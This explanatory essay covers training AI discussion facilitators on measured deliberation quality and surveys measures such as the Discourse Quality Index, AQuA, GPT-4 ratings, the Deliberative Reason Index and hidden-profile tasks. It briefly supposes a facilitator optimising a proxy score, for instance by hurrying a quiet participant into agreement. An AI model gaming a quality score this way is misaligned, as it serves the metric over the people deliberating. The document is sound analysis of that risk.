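# Training AI facilitators on measured deliberation quality, and the risks of optimising a proxy for good discourse

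## What an AI facilitator does and what it would mean to train one on discussion quality

An AI facilitator is a language model that helps a live group discussion by inviting people to speak, asking questions, summarising what the group has covered, or staying quiet. Most follow instructions that a developer wrote by hand and refined by trial and error. More recently, researchers have begun to improve facilitators automatically, using scores meant to measure how good a discussion was. Whether this leads to better discussions depends on what the scores measure, and on whether they still measure it once a system has learned to raise them.

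*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, shows the job in a simple form. Three strangers in a text chat, identified by animal aliases, had up to ten minutes to agree on which of three charities should receive a $3 donation. If they could not agree, a random draw settled it. Each time someone posted a message, the platform sent the transcript to the facilitator model, which returned a decision to speak or stay silent, a reason for the timing, and the text of any message. If another participant wrote something in the meantime, the platform discarded the draft and queried the model again. The model received only the task instructions, the aliases and the chat.

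Suppose that four minutes into a three-person discussion, one person has argued twice for an eye-care charity in India, a second has replied that this is fine, and the third has written nothing. The model could invite the third person to speak, ask the second what they like about the choice, or point out that two of the three agree and suggest wrapping up. It could also stay silent, since the third person may be typing. A sensible human might do any of these, and each would take the conversation in a slightly different direction. Across the three kinds of task in the study, the facilitator worked from hand-written prompts and usually decided to say nothing. It wrote about five messages per discussion, including a scripted welcome, while the groups wrote about 22.

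### What counts as good deliberation

Judging one of those moves to be better than another requires some idea of what the discussion is for. Political theorists have argued about this for decades in their work on deliberation. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) define deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that bad deliberation still counts as deliberation. *Deliberation and Development* (2015) describes deliberation as one of three ways a democratic society makes decisions, along with voting and bargaining.

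Discussion quality is judged by further standards. Two have gone almost unchallenged: participants should respect one another, which includes listening actively and trying to understand what a speaker means, and nobody should get their way through threats or force. The duty to give reasons has been more disputed. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* calls it the first and most important characteristic of deliberative democracy, but critics objected that it favours people who talk as if they were in a seminar. Many theorists now ask instead for "relevant considerations", which can include stories and personal testimony.

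The standard of equality has changed too. Early writers spoke of equal voice or equal influence, until the theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson pressed for equal opportunity to influence. Under strictly equal influence, a bad argument would have to move people as much as a good one. Scoring a discussion by how much each person says gives at best a rough sign of equal opportunity. Another standard is openness to revision. In a definition discussed in a Politika essay, Simone Chambers asks that participants be willing to change their preferences in light of what they hear.

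Chambers adds that consensus need not be the ultimate aim, but theorists disagree about this. The young Jürgen Habermas wrote of people reaching unanimity through long mutual enlightenment. Joshua Cohen made reasoned consensus the aim of ideal deliberation but accepted that a group might not reach it and would then have to vote. Later theorists want agreement where people's interests and values are compatible, and a clear account of the conflict and a fair compromise where they are not. Bächtiger and colleagues say the choice between the older and newer ideals is still contested.

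Choosing a score that rises whenever a group agrees therefore means favouring one ideal of discussion over others. In the charity chat, a facilitator would score higher if it hurried the silent third person into agreeing. But *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025), which reports on interviews with 22 professional facilitators from six continents, found that some step in to stop a group from deciding too quickly, for example by playing devil's advocate or adding complications. Researchers have nonetheless developed measures for parts of these ideals, such as the Discourse Quality Index, AQuA and the Deliberative Reason Index.

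### Facilitators, moderators and mediators

Facilitation has no settled definition. The practitioners in the study by Beacock and Saltz compared themselves to conductors, referees and containers that "hold" a group. They agreed that most of the work is process design, much of it finished before anyone enters the room, so a model that only reacts to a chat does a fraction of the job. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes facilitation from moderation, which usually means flagging or removing unwanted posts. It finds no agreed taxonomy of facilitators' interventions, though the milder ones include explaining the rules, summarising key points, balancing participation and helping people improve their contributions.

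An AI mediator collects written opinions and drafts statements that the group might endorse, but unlike a facilitator, it doesn't run the conversation. The main example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) expressly leaves speaking time and the flow of talk outside the system's role. This difference matters a lot for training, because people can compare and rank a mediator's drafts, whereas a facilitator's question changes the conversation that follows, and nobody can see how the same conversation would have gone without it.

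### Why anyone wants to train one

Skilled facilitators are in short supply. A competent one keeps time, draws out quiet people and watches for distress and imbalances of power, while keeping track of the conversation. Organisers around the world have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar forums, and *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) calls the shortage of facilitators a bottleneck to spreading the practice. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) notes that a professional would cost too much for five-minute work meetings and quick committee votes. Social media sites host hundreds of thousands of discussions a day, according to *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025), far too many for human facilitators to cover.

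People want AI facilitators because human ones are scarce. One reason to train them, rather than just write instructions for an off-the-shelf model, is that instructions cover only the situations their author thought of. Liu and colleagues wrote expert prompts and refined them in pilot studies with real participants, but the prompts didn't tell the model what to do when someone leaves halfway through, which can make an agreement impossible to carry out.

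Timing is even harder to put into words. Missing the right moment lets a dispute escalate, while stepping in needlessly can make a thread more toxic. Korre and colleagues report that even experienced human facilitators lack confidence in their ability to spot the right moment. In simulated discussions, with models playing the participants, Tsirmpas and colleagues found that facilitator models intervened even when nothing called for it. The mostly silent facilitator in the charity chat suggests that language models don't always do this, but the simulations show how badly an untrained model can misjudge whether to intervene.

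Training a model normally requires some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can check a sum or the result of a chess game, but facilitation has no correct answers to check against. Whether a facilitator's question helped depends on how the particular participants took it, and no one can rerun the same discussion with a different question. Human raters can judge instead, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree when the judgement is subjective. A developer who wants a model to learn more than a person can write down needs a substitute for correct answers, and a discussion quality score is the obvious candidate.

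Some of the people who know facilitation best would rather not automate it. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that democracies need more citizens who can facilitate, and that a group that relies on a machine doesn't get better at running its own discussions. They would like any facilitator, human or AI, to withdraw as the group becomes able to manage alone. They favour AI that supports a human facilitator, for example by transcribing the discussion or privately nudging a novice. Most of the practitioners who spoke to Beacock and Saltz likewise wanted tools that complement their work, and stressed that saving time is not always useful when the slow, difficult part is what builds trust. The objection to automating facilitation is strong for a citizens' assembly, where practice in deliberating is part of the purpose, but weaker for a five-minute meeting, where the realistic alternative is no facilitator.

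### How a score changes a facilitator

Each round of training scores a discussion and uses the score to change what the facilitator does in later ones. It does this by changing the *policy*, the rule that determines what the facilitator does in each situation. The policy may be stored in the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, or in written instructions that the model reads before every decision. The *reward* is the number or preference that training pushes the policy to increase.

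Participants could supply the reward themselves through a questionnaire after each discussion, but training may require thousands of judgements. Developers therefore often use a *reward model* or an *LLM judge* instead. A reward model is trained on past human ratings or rankings to predict new ones. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model that scores or compares outputs against criteria in its prompt.

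Every reward involves a *target*, which is what people want, and a *proxy*, which is the measurable stand-in that gets scored instead. The study by Liu and colleagues contains a small example in how it rewarded its human participants. In one task, groups discussed a policy question such as police use of live facial recognition, and the researchers offered each person $2 for high-quality engagement, which was the target. The proxy was six substantive messages of more than five words each. A participant who made one decisive argument and stopped would earn no bonus, while someone who sent six wordy but unhelpful messages might. Only about a fifth of participants earned the bonus, so the rule was not widely exploited, though it could have been.

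How much such a gap matters depends on how strongly the score influences the policy. Developers can apply a score in at least five ways, which can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest influence. This order is based on reasoning rather than an experiment. It depends on how many alternatives developers use the score to reject, and on whether each round of scoring builds on the last.

The gentlest way to optimise a facilitator for discussion quality is to use the score to choose between prompts. Parisi and colleagues compared two sets of facilitator instructions on the same model, one centred on summaries and one on a list of common conversational failures, along with groups that had no facilitator. A team that then deployed the higher-scoring instructions would be using the score to make a single choice between two texts that a person had written and could read.

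Generating several drafts and keeping the one with the best score gives the score more influence over the output. The Habermas Machine can generate 32 candidate statements, use a reward model to predict how each group member would rank them, and return the winner of a simulated election. A choice among 32 options carries five bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two, and the system makes a new choice for every statement it returns. Selection alone does not train the drafting model, so the same model writes the next batch.

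Liu and colleagues froze the facilitator model's weights and had a language model revise a written playbook over many rounds, with an LLM judge comparing each new version with the previous one. The effects of the judge's verdicts accumulate, so a bias in the judge could shape the rules a little more in every round. A person can still inspect the playbook, because it is a list of rules in English.

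Fine-tuning on high-scoring examples changes the model's weights, and nobody can read those weights to see what it has learned. The Habermas Machine uses a drafting model that was fine-tuned in this way on statements participants had rated highly. Because people had already read and approved those statements, there is some limit on how far a single round of fine-tuning can stray.

Reinforcement learning loosens that limit. The model produces behaviour, training updates the model according to a score, and the updated model produces more behaviour, so it can move towards whatever scores well. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every member of a team. At each speaking turn, the system samples several candidate messages from the same point in the conversation, scores them all, and picks one at random to continue. It then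 updates the weights with a variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and repeats the process. A penalty for drifting too far from a reference model helps preserve the model's general abilities.

*JudgePanel* (2026) is closer to the subject because it includes a reward for discussion quality in a model that reaches verdicts through a simulated panel. The reward is 1.0, the maximum, for a panel that agrees from the start and is right, even though it has discussed nothing, and zero for a panel that is unanimous and wrong. This is sensible for a system meant to reach correct verdicts, but it would be a poor measure of discussion quality for three people choosing a charity, where there is no correct answer.

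The five methods overlap in practice. Choosing the best of ten thousand drafts could optimise a score more strongly than a brief fine-tuning run, and a developer can combine several methods, as in the Habermas Machine. All five raise the concern known as Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

A measure of good facilitation can diverge from its target even before anyone trains a model on it. Parisi and colleagues found that people preferred discussions with an AI facilitator and named inclusiveness as their main reason, yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed participation becoming more equal. The facilitators were general-purpose chat models following written prompts, and the researchers had not trained them on participants' ratings. A developer who used participants' preference as the reward would be optimising a proxy that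 already failed to track one of the things it was supposed to represent.

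## How the quality of a deliberation is measured

Researchers judge a discussion from four kinds of evidence: the transcript, what participants report afterwards, how their positions changed, and, in tasks designed to have a right answer, whether the group found it. A developer could train a facilitator on any of these, but the same conversation can score well on one and badly on another. For example, a group may argue politely and at length without anyone's reasoning improving, or it may reach the right answer because one member bullied the others.

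### Coding speeches by hand

Many transcript measures derive from the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). They based it on Habermas's discourse ethics, a theory of what a fair exchange of reasons requires. A coder goes through the transcript speech by speech, counting each interruption as a separate speech, and scores only the parts that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen. The coder leaves out everything else, including clarifying questions. A facilitator mostly asks questions and summarises, so the DQI can reflect good facilitation only through what the participants say afterwards.

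Each speech that contains a demand then receives a code in seven categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of a particular group; 1: neutral; 2: the common good, either as the greatest good for the greatest number or as help for the worst off |
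| Respect for groups | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicit either way; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for others' demands | The same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but belittles them; 2: neutral; 3: explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a fixed position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to a different debate; 2: offers a compromise that fits this one |

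Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a five-hour House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. One MP asked the government to keep supporting a fair-treatment programme but gave no reason, and scored 0 for justification. Another hinted that without receipts parents might spend a childcare allowance on washing machines, and scored 1 because she never connected the hint to an argument. A third said that taxing husbands and wives separately gives abused women the courage to leave, which scored 2 as a complete justification. An MP who gave three reasons for extending family-friendly employment policies to fathers scored 3, the highest code.

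These codes depend on the structure of an argument, not on whether it is true. The claim about separate taxation would still score 2 if tax rules had no effect on whether women leave violent partners. This is deliberate, because coders who had to judge the truth of political arguments would bring in their own politics.

Two members of the team coded the debate independently and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. Of the 504, 112 had an obvious answer, because nobody complained of an interruption and every speech mentioned the interests of some group. On the other 392, the coders agreed 89% of the time, which is still high. They agreed less often on the level of justification, matching on 73% of speeches. Both coders had helped to design the index, so people learning it from a manual might agree less often, although later tests by other researchers also found good agreement.

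### Turning seven codes into one number

Training usually needs a single score for each discussion, or at least a judgement of which of two discussions is better. Steenbergen and colleagues expected the seven categories to correlate well enough for their scores to be added together. A chapter by André Bächtiger, Marlène Gerber and Eléonore Fournier-Tombs in the handbook *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues, 2022) tests this on 29 parliamentary debates in Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Sophisticated justification correlated with appeals to the common good (0.61), and respect correlated with constructive proposals (0.39). But justification had almost no correlation with respect (0.08) or constructive proposals (−0.04). Justification was more sophisticated in public debates, while respect and compromise were more common in debates behind closed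 doors.

Adding up the codes would therefore give similar totals to a debate in which speakers gave good reasons but showed contempt and to a friendly negotiation in which nobody explained much. Researchers found a different pattern at Europolis, an event that brought together citizens from across Europe. They checked whether each speaker had met each standard at least once during the discussion, rather than averaging over speeches. Scored this way, the standards were correlated, and people who justified their views well also tended to listen respectfully. Whether "deliberative quality" is a single quality seems to depend on who is talking and how researchers score the discussion.

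Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs also propose a scale that doesn't add separate scores together. Speakers must first give a decent reason, then refer to what others said, then offer a sophisticated justification, and finally make their references explicitly respectful. Each step counts only if the speaker has taken the ones before it. Of 180 Europolis speakers, 28% reached the top and 22% stayed at the bottom. The order of the steps is itself a value judgement, because someone who responds warmly to everyone but never argues for a position scores zero. The political theorist Dennis Thompson objects to any single score because it hides which standards a discussion met and which it failed. A developer can read seven separate scores, but to train on them they must still decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how much disrespect a good argument can make up for.

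### Automatic scores and LLM ratings

Hand coding is too slow for training. One early system, DelibAnalysis, learned from a hand-coded sample, usually under 1% of the comments, and sorted the rest into low, medium and high quality using features such as particular phrases, parts of speech and the number of characters. It generally matched the human codes at least 80% of the time, even though a character count has no direct connection with good reasoning.

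*AQuA* (2024), by Behrendt and colleagues, extends this idea with adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a language model for one task. The adapters predict about twenty features of a contribution, such as justification, respect and sarcasm, and the system combines the predictions into one score. According to the paper's subtitle, the method combines the views of experts and non-experts. The score is quick to compute and repeatable, and the study of language models described below uses a scale from 0 to 4. The system has at least the limits of the human coding it was trained on. If human coders cannot tell a sincere argument from a calculated one, a model trained to reproduce their codes cannot learn the difference.

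A general-purpose model can do a similar job without special training. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rate contributions on Stanford's online deliberation platform. Small groups on the platform talk by video in turns of up to 45 seconds, and software manages the queue. For each contribution, GPT-4 received the topic, all earlier contributions on that agenda item, and one of four statements to agree or disagree with on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight research assistants rated 30 of the same contributions.

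| The contribution... | Average human rating | Average GPT-4 rating | Agreement among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes examples or anecdotes that support the speaker's point | 3.14 | 2.50 | 0.52 |
| introduces new ideas, perspectives or solutions | 3.35 | 2.93 | 0.45 |
| builds on earlier statements and the proposal | 3.79 | 4.03 | 0.61 |
| raises points likely to improve the discussion that follows | 3.79 | 4.10 | 0.50 |

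On the agreement scale, 1 means everyone gave the same rating and 0 means the ratings were as spread out as random ones. Values around 0.5 correspond to a typical spread of about one point on the five-point rating scale, so the assistants often disagreed about whether a contribution was a 3 or a 4. GPT-4 also consistently gave lower ratings than people did for anecdotes and novelty, and slightly higher ratings for the rest.

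Gelauff and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with the average of the human raters. GPT-4 came closer to that average than single assistants did. Pairs of assistants did better than GPT-4 on anecdotes but not on the other three criteria, and groups of three did better on all four. This makes GPT-4 roughly as useful as one or two trained students, at a cost of less than $4 for a 45-minute discussion. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from 30 contributions to one event. Comparing raters with an average also favours those who avoid extremes, and GPT-4's ratings on the last two criteria clustered around 4.

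The assistants also rated scores and one-sentence explanations from each other and from GPT-4, without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's by a wide margin. This shows that the model's explanations were convincing, but not that its ratings were right. The fourth criterion is especially hard to check because it requires a forecast. Gelauff and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with people's, not with how the discussion went.

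The two approaches also differ on what counts as a good contribution. Under the DQI, a speaker who supports a demand only with an illustration gets 1 out of 3 for an "inferior" justification. On the Stanford platform, the criterion that Gelauff and colleagues call justification specifically calls for examples and anecdotes, so the same speaker could get 5 out of 5. A facilitator trained on the DQI score would learn to ask speakers why their conclusions follow, while one trained on the Stanford score would learn to ask them for examples.

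Both also leave out short remarks. The DQI excludes anything without a demand, and Gelauff and colleagues left out contributions of fewer than 100 characters, partly because speech recognition handles them badly. "I hadn't thought of that" has only 24 characters but may be the most important remark in a discussion. An LLM judge that reads the whole conversation, like the one in the study by Liu and colleagues, can at least take such a remark into account.

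### Storytelling, rhetoric and protest

The dispute over anecdotes is part of an older argument over the duty to give reasons. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young wanted room for testimony, storytelling and rhetoric, and objected that rewarding formal argument can further marginalise people who already have less power. For example, a tenant who describes three winters without heating tells the group something important about housing policy, but under the original DQI she may score below a landlord who gives two clear reasons for leaving the rules alone.

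In response, users of the DQI have added a code for personal stories, and some versions also count how often members of different social groups speak and whether anyone answers them. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs also note that people at Europolis who gave sophisticated justifications tended to tell stories as well, and conclude that the contrast between the two may be misleading. This shows that skilled speakers use stories too, but it answers only part of the objection. Sanders and Young were worried about people who rely on stories because they lack the training or confidence for anything else. Storytelling was also the easiest standard to meet at Europolis, so it did little to separate the best speakers from the rest.

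Protest scores worse than storytelling because it conflicts with the scoring rules themselves. Someone who walks out leaves no speech to code. Someone who stays and condemns a proposal as an insult gets a 0 for respect towards demands, and a refusal to bargain over a basic right gets a 0 for constructive politics. The DQI gives some credit to advocates for the poor, since it treats an appeal to help the worst off as an appeal to the common good, but they still have to make it politely to earn full marks.

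Bächtiger and John Parkinson have since argued that standards should vary with the setting. In a parliament, the quality of argument matters because members must account for their decisions to the public, while in a citizens' forum respectful exchange may matter more. On this view, no single index can cover every kind of political talk, and a protest can improve public debate without meeting the standards of a citizens' jury. This is a reasonable defence of the DQI as a research tool, since researchers can choose a version that suits the setting. The defence is weaker for a facilitator trained on one fixed score, which may treat a participant's anger in a small group as poor deliberation.

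Another criticism is that the measures take an outsider's point of view. Martin King argues that discourse ethics is about the understanding people reach with one another, so a proper evaluation must ask how the participants themselves saw the discussion. The purpose of a speech can also depend on its setting. A long justification may inform colleagues in a private committee but mainly advertise the party in a televised debate.

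Sincerity raises the same problem. Steenbergen and colleagues left it out of the DQI, although Habermas's theory requires it, because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences. Michael Neblo and colleagues later asked politically diverse coders to judge sincerity, and the coders agreed about 80% of the time. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs would like every assessment to include a code for sincerity. But agreement shows only that the coders formed the same impression of a speech, and a practised speaker can mislead them all.

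### Asking the participants

Researchers can also survey participants after a discussion, asking whether they felt heard, felt safe to disagree, and were satisfied with the process or the result. Each person answers on a scale, and the researchers average the answers. Some information can only come from the participants. For example, a transcript can show that a woman stopped speaking after ten minutes, but only she knows whether she had run out of things to say or had decided that speaking was not worth the trouble.

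Mary Scudder's Listening Quality Index, which has its own chapter in the handbook, combines participants' reports with observation. It scores each listener separately for each speaker, so in a group of four, everyone gets three scores. The lowest level is not listening at all. To move up, the listener must, in order, say they listened, let the speaker finish, remember what the speaker said, respond, and respond with substance. At the top level, the speaker must also report feeling heard. Each level requires all the earlier ones, so a listener who cuts the speaker off stays near the bottom even if they remember every word, and the speaker's report of feeling heard counts only if the listener has done everything else.

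Scudder puts feeling heard last because it is unreliable on its own. People may take continued disagreement as proof that nobody listened, even when the others listened carefully and remained unconvinced. A warm acknowledgement can also make someone feel heard by a group that then ignores their point.

Participants' reports of safety and satisfaction have a similar weakness. A like-minded group may feel safe because nobody has said anything difficult. Someone who gave up a cherished belief during the discussion may leave less satisfied than if the subject had never come up. Participants also cannot report what they never learned, such as a relevant fact that one member withheld, and people who leave in frustration may never fill in the form. Parisi and colleagues found that people praised AI facilitation for an inclusiveness that was not reflected in who spoke, which suggests that this problem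 occurs in practice.

Participants' reports are the best evidence of whether they found a discussion bearable, and a facilitator that made groups miserable would be a failure however good the transcripts looked. But the reports are weak evidence of whether the group reasoned well.

### Measuring agreement and consistency

Another approach is to measure what people think before and after the conversation, without analysing the conversation itself. The simplest version measures agreement, for example by counting how many members support the same option. This is easy and objective, but people may agree because of pressure or fatigue as well as for good reasons.

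The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) tries to measure shared reasoning instead. Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri describe it in the handbook by Ercan and colleagues. They start from the idea that people can disagree about what to do while agreeing on what the disagreement is about. Two neighbours may agree that a new road would bring jobs and damage a forest. If one cares more about jobs and the other about the forest, they should want different things, and each can see why. Deliberation theorists call this shared understanding *meta-consensus*.

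To measure it, researchers give each participant a survey in two parts. In the first, participants rate how far they agree with a set of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about the issue drawn from public debate. In the second, they rank several policies, usually five to ten. For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how similar their answers are on each part, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If two people reason consistently with each other, the two correlations should be close, because the more they agree on the considerations, the more similar their policy rankings should be.

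Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a compact formula:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average, over all pairs, of the absolute gap between their correlation on considerations and their correlation on policy preferences)

Suppose Ana and Ben have a correlation of 0.7 on considerations and 0.5 on policies, a gap of 0.2. Ana and Chloe have 0.6 and 0, a gap of 0.6, because they see the issue similarly but their policy rankings are uncorrelated. Ben and Chloe have 0.5 and 0.1, a gap of 0.4. The average gap is 0.4, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a discussion halves every gap, the average falls to 0.2 and the DRI rises to 0.6.

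Niemeyer and Veri's original definition gives different numbers for a group this small. They plot each pair as a point on a graph, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on policies along the other, and measure the distance to the diagonal, where the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2. They then rescale the average distance by λ, which is meant to be the largest average distance possible for a group of that size:

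DRI = 1 − 2 × (average distance ÷ λ)

For large groups, λ approaches √2/2, or about 0.71, and the definition becomes Flechtner's formula. For three people, Niemeyer and Veri put λ at 0.47, and the definition becomes 1 minus three times the average gap. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then go from −0.2 to 0.4, rather than from 0.2 to 0.6 as under the compact formula.

Both versions are supposed to run from −1 to 1. Scores cannot exceed 1, but they can fall below −1, because the scaling assumes that in a large group the average gap cannot exceed 1, while the gap for a single pair can reach 2. For example, if three people have identical views on every consideration, and two of them rank the policies identically while the third reverses the order, the gaps are 0, 2 and 2, and the compact formula gives about −1.67. Real groups rarely score anywhere near this low, and most observed scores are above zero.

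The number of policies in the survey also affects the score. If people rated 30 considerations and ranked ten policies at random, the average gap would be about 0.3 and the DRI about 0.4 under the compact formula. With only five policies, the DRI would be about 0.15, because correlations between shorter rankings vary more. Niemeyer and Veri warn against directly comparing scores from different surveys. *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, includes a test of whether a group's score could have arisen by chance. It offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula, so a reported DRI means little unless readers know how it was calculated.

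### What the DRI can and cannot detect

The DRI can detect changes that a count of opinions would miss. Niemeyer and Veri describe a citizens' jury of twelve people in Far North Queensland, Australia, who considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through a World Heritage rainforest. Before they deliberated, most jurors agreed that the rainforest and nearby reef deserved protection, yet they were divided over the road and leaned towards upgrading it. Niemeyer and Veri blame misleading campaign arguments that had drawn attention to a few symbolic points. The jurors changed few of their views on the considerations, apart from those the misinformation had affected, but their policy preferences moved sharply. A strong majority ended up wanting to close the road, and the DRI rose from −0.02 to 0.49.

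The index also rose in the vast majority of the 19 deliberative cases that Niemeyer and Veri summarise. In two studies, comparison groups that filled in the surveys without deliberating showed no significant change. This is good evidence that the DRI responds to something in organised deliberation, not just to people taking the survey twice.

The index does not measure diversity of views. If every member of a group gives identical answers, every correlation is 1, every gap is 0, and the group gets a perfect score. Two people who disagree completely about both the considerations and the policies also score 1, because the size of people's differences doesn't affect the score as long as those differences are consistent. The index's designers intended this, since they wanted a measure that does not penalise disagreement. But it means that the score alone gives an organiser no reason to invite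 anyone with a different outlook.

The measure also doesn't assess whether claims are true. A group that unanimously accepts a false claim and draws the same conclusions from it can score 1. A group can also score 1 if its members first picked a policy and then adjusted their considerations to justify it, because the formula measures only whether the two parts match. The score also depends on which statements the survey includes. Vague statements that everyone can accept may produce a high score before anyone has spoken, and leaving out a crucial consideration may produce a misleadingly low one.

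Critics of the DQI would have similar objections to the DRI. Flechtner acknowledges that it does not measure power, recognition or forms of communication that do not fit into statements for people to rate. Because the DRI does not assess how people spoke, it avoids rewarding a formal speaking style, but it also cannot detect whether one person silenced another before the group reached a consistent result.

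It also has practical drawbacks as a training signal. Every participant must complete a long survey twice, and the whole discussion yields a single change in score, from which a developer cannot tell which of the facilitator's messages helped.

### Good transcripts without much reasoning: the Flechtner study

Flechtner compared transcript scores with the DRI in groups made up only of language models. Five models discussed a topic over two rounds, and each completed the DRI survey before and after. The topics ranged from climate policy to a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and came from 12 citizens' assemblies that had already collected survey answers from human participants. The study covered 11 model configurations built from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, including two that mixed models from different companies.

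Each configuration worked on each topic five times under each of three conditions, for 1,980 runs in total. In the first condition, the models only took the survey twice. In the second, a short prompt told them to deliberate. In the third, a longer prompt also asked them to be respectful, give reasons, consider the common good and avoid settling too early.

| Measure | Model groups | Human groups |
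|---|---|---|
| Average AQuA score (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI from deliberating | 0.03 with the longer prompt | 0.10 |
| Starting diversity of views | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | up by 0.3 to 0.4 | down by 1.2 |

The models scored within a few hundredths of the human average on AQuA. This result is less impressive because half of the conversations came from a prompt that practically listed what raises a DQI score. The human average also comes from Europolis, so the people and the models discussed different topics.

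Their reasoning improved much less. With the longer prompt, the DRI rose by about 0.029, under a third of the human gain of 0.099. One statistical test detected a small overall effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.004 to 0.076, so the deliberation may have had no effect. The gain was even smaller with the shorter prompt. Results also varied greatly by topic. The largest improvement, about 0.24, was on the Fremantle bridge, a concrete local question, while scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on a policy about begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

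Low diversity may explain part of this. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between members' survey answers, and the models started at about a third of the human level. Mixing models from different companies raised their average only from 6.5 to about 9.5. In the transcripts, the models acknowledged one another, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policy frameworks together, but rarely defended incompatible positions. Flechtner calls the result "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow" deliberation. The small DRI gain could also be read less harshly, since models that begin with a shared outlook have less room to improve.

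In a smaller pilot, Flechtner tried to add the missing disagreement. He grouped real assembly members by their views, had a language model write a description of each outlook, and gave one to each of the five models in a group. Across 60 discussions on three topics, starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI still did not improve (it changed by −0.058, which was not statistically significant). The models came to agree more about the considerations (by 0.066) but not about the policies (−0.008). In the human assemblies on those topics, agreement rose on both, and more on the policies (0.104) than on the considerations (0.077).

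Flechtner concludes that models tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences, the opposite of what deliberation should do. The pilot shows only that the considerations changed and the policy rankings did not. If the considerations had changed to fit the preferences, the DRI should have gone up. The instructions may also have caused the result, since they required each model to hold its assigned viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, so a model that kept its policy ranking was following them. The groups were also unusual, because one of the five outlooks on energy policy came from a single person out of 29 yet received a fifth of the seats.

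The main study shows that a conversation can earn a human-level transcript score without the improvement in reasoning seen in human assemblies. This matters when choosing a reward, because a developer who saw AQuA scores of 2.94 could not tell from them whether the participants' reasoning had improved. But every participant in the study was a model, so it cannot show that a facilitator with good transcript scores would fail to help people reason. Flechtner also did not train anything on AQuA or the DRI, so optimisation did not cause the gap between the two measures.

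### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by giving the group a problem with a right answer. In a *hidden-profile task*, they divide the relevant facts among the members so that nobody can find the best option alone.

Suppose three people must choose between two sites for a clinic. Riverside has six advantages and Hilltop has three, all equally important. Each person knows all three of Hilltop's advantages but only two of Riverside's, and no two people know the same ones. If they voted before talking, they would all choose Hilltop, the worse site. They can learn that Riverside is better only by telling each other what the others don't know. The score is the percentage of groups that choose Riverside. Researchers can also count how many of Riverside's six advantages were mentioned, which shows where a failed group went wrong.

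This kind of measure is the hardest of the four to dispute. No coder has to decide what counts as respect, a polished speaking style does not raise the score by itself, and early agreement, which would score well on a measure of consensus, leads the group to choose the wrong site. It also measures something a facilitator could plausibly improve, by asking a quiet member what they know or by delaying the vote.

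The drawback is that each discussion provides very little information, because a group is scored only as right or wrong. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need nearly 400 groups per facilitator to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one. The score also doesn't show how the group reached its answer. Three people who patiently pooled their notes get the same score as three who gave their notes to the loudest member and followed that person's instructions, if both groups reach the same answer.

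The larger difficulty is that most subjects of public deliberation have no single correct answer. Flechtner argues that success on problems with checkable answers does not guarantee success on questions where people legitimately want different things, because those questions require weighing values as well as collecting facts. A facilitator that is good at drawing out unshared information would probably help a citizens' assembly on housing, where residents also know things that others don't. But a hidden-profile score cannot show whether the facilitator would help them once they had all the facts and still disagreed.

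## Training on predicted agreement: the Habermas Machine and related systems

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, learns from a simpler signal than any index of deliberation quality. Its developers used people's ratings and rankings of earlier drafts to train it to write statements that each member of a group would endorse. These ratings and rankings are easy to collect and require no theory of good argument, but they contain no direct information about how anyone reasoned.

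### Writing for a group that disagrees

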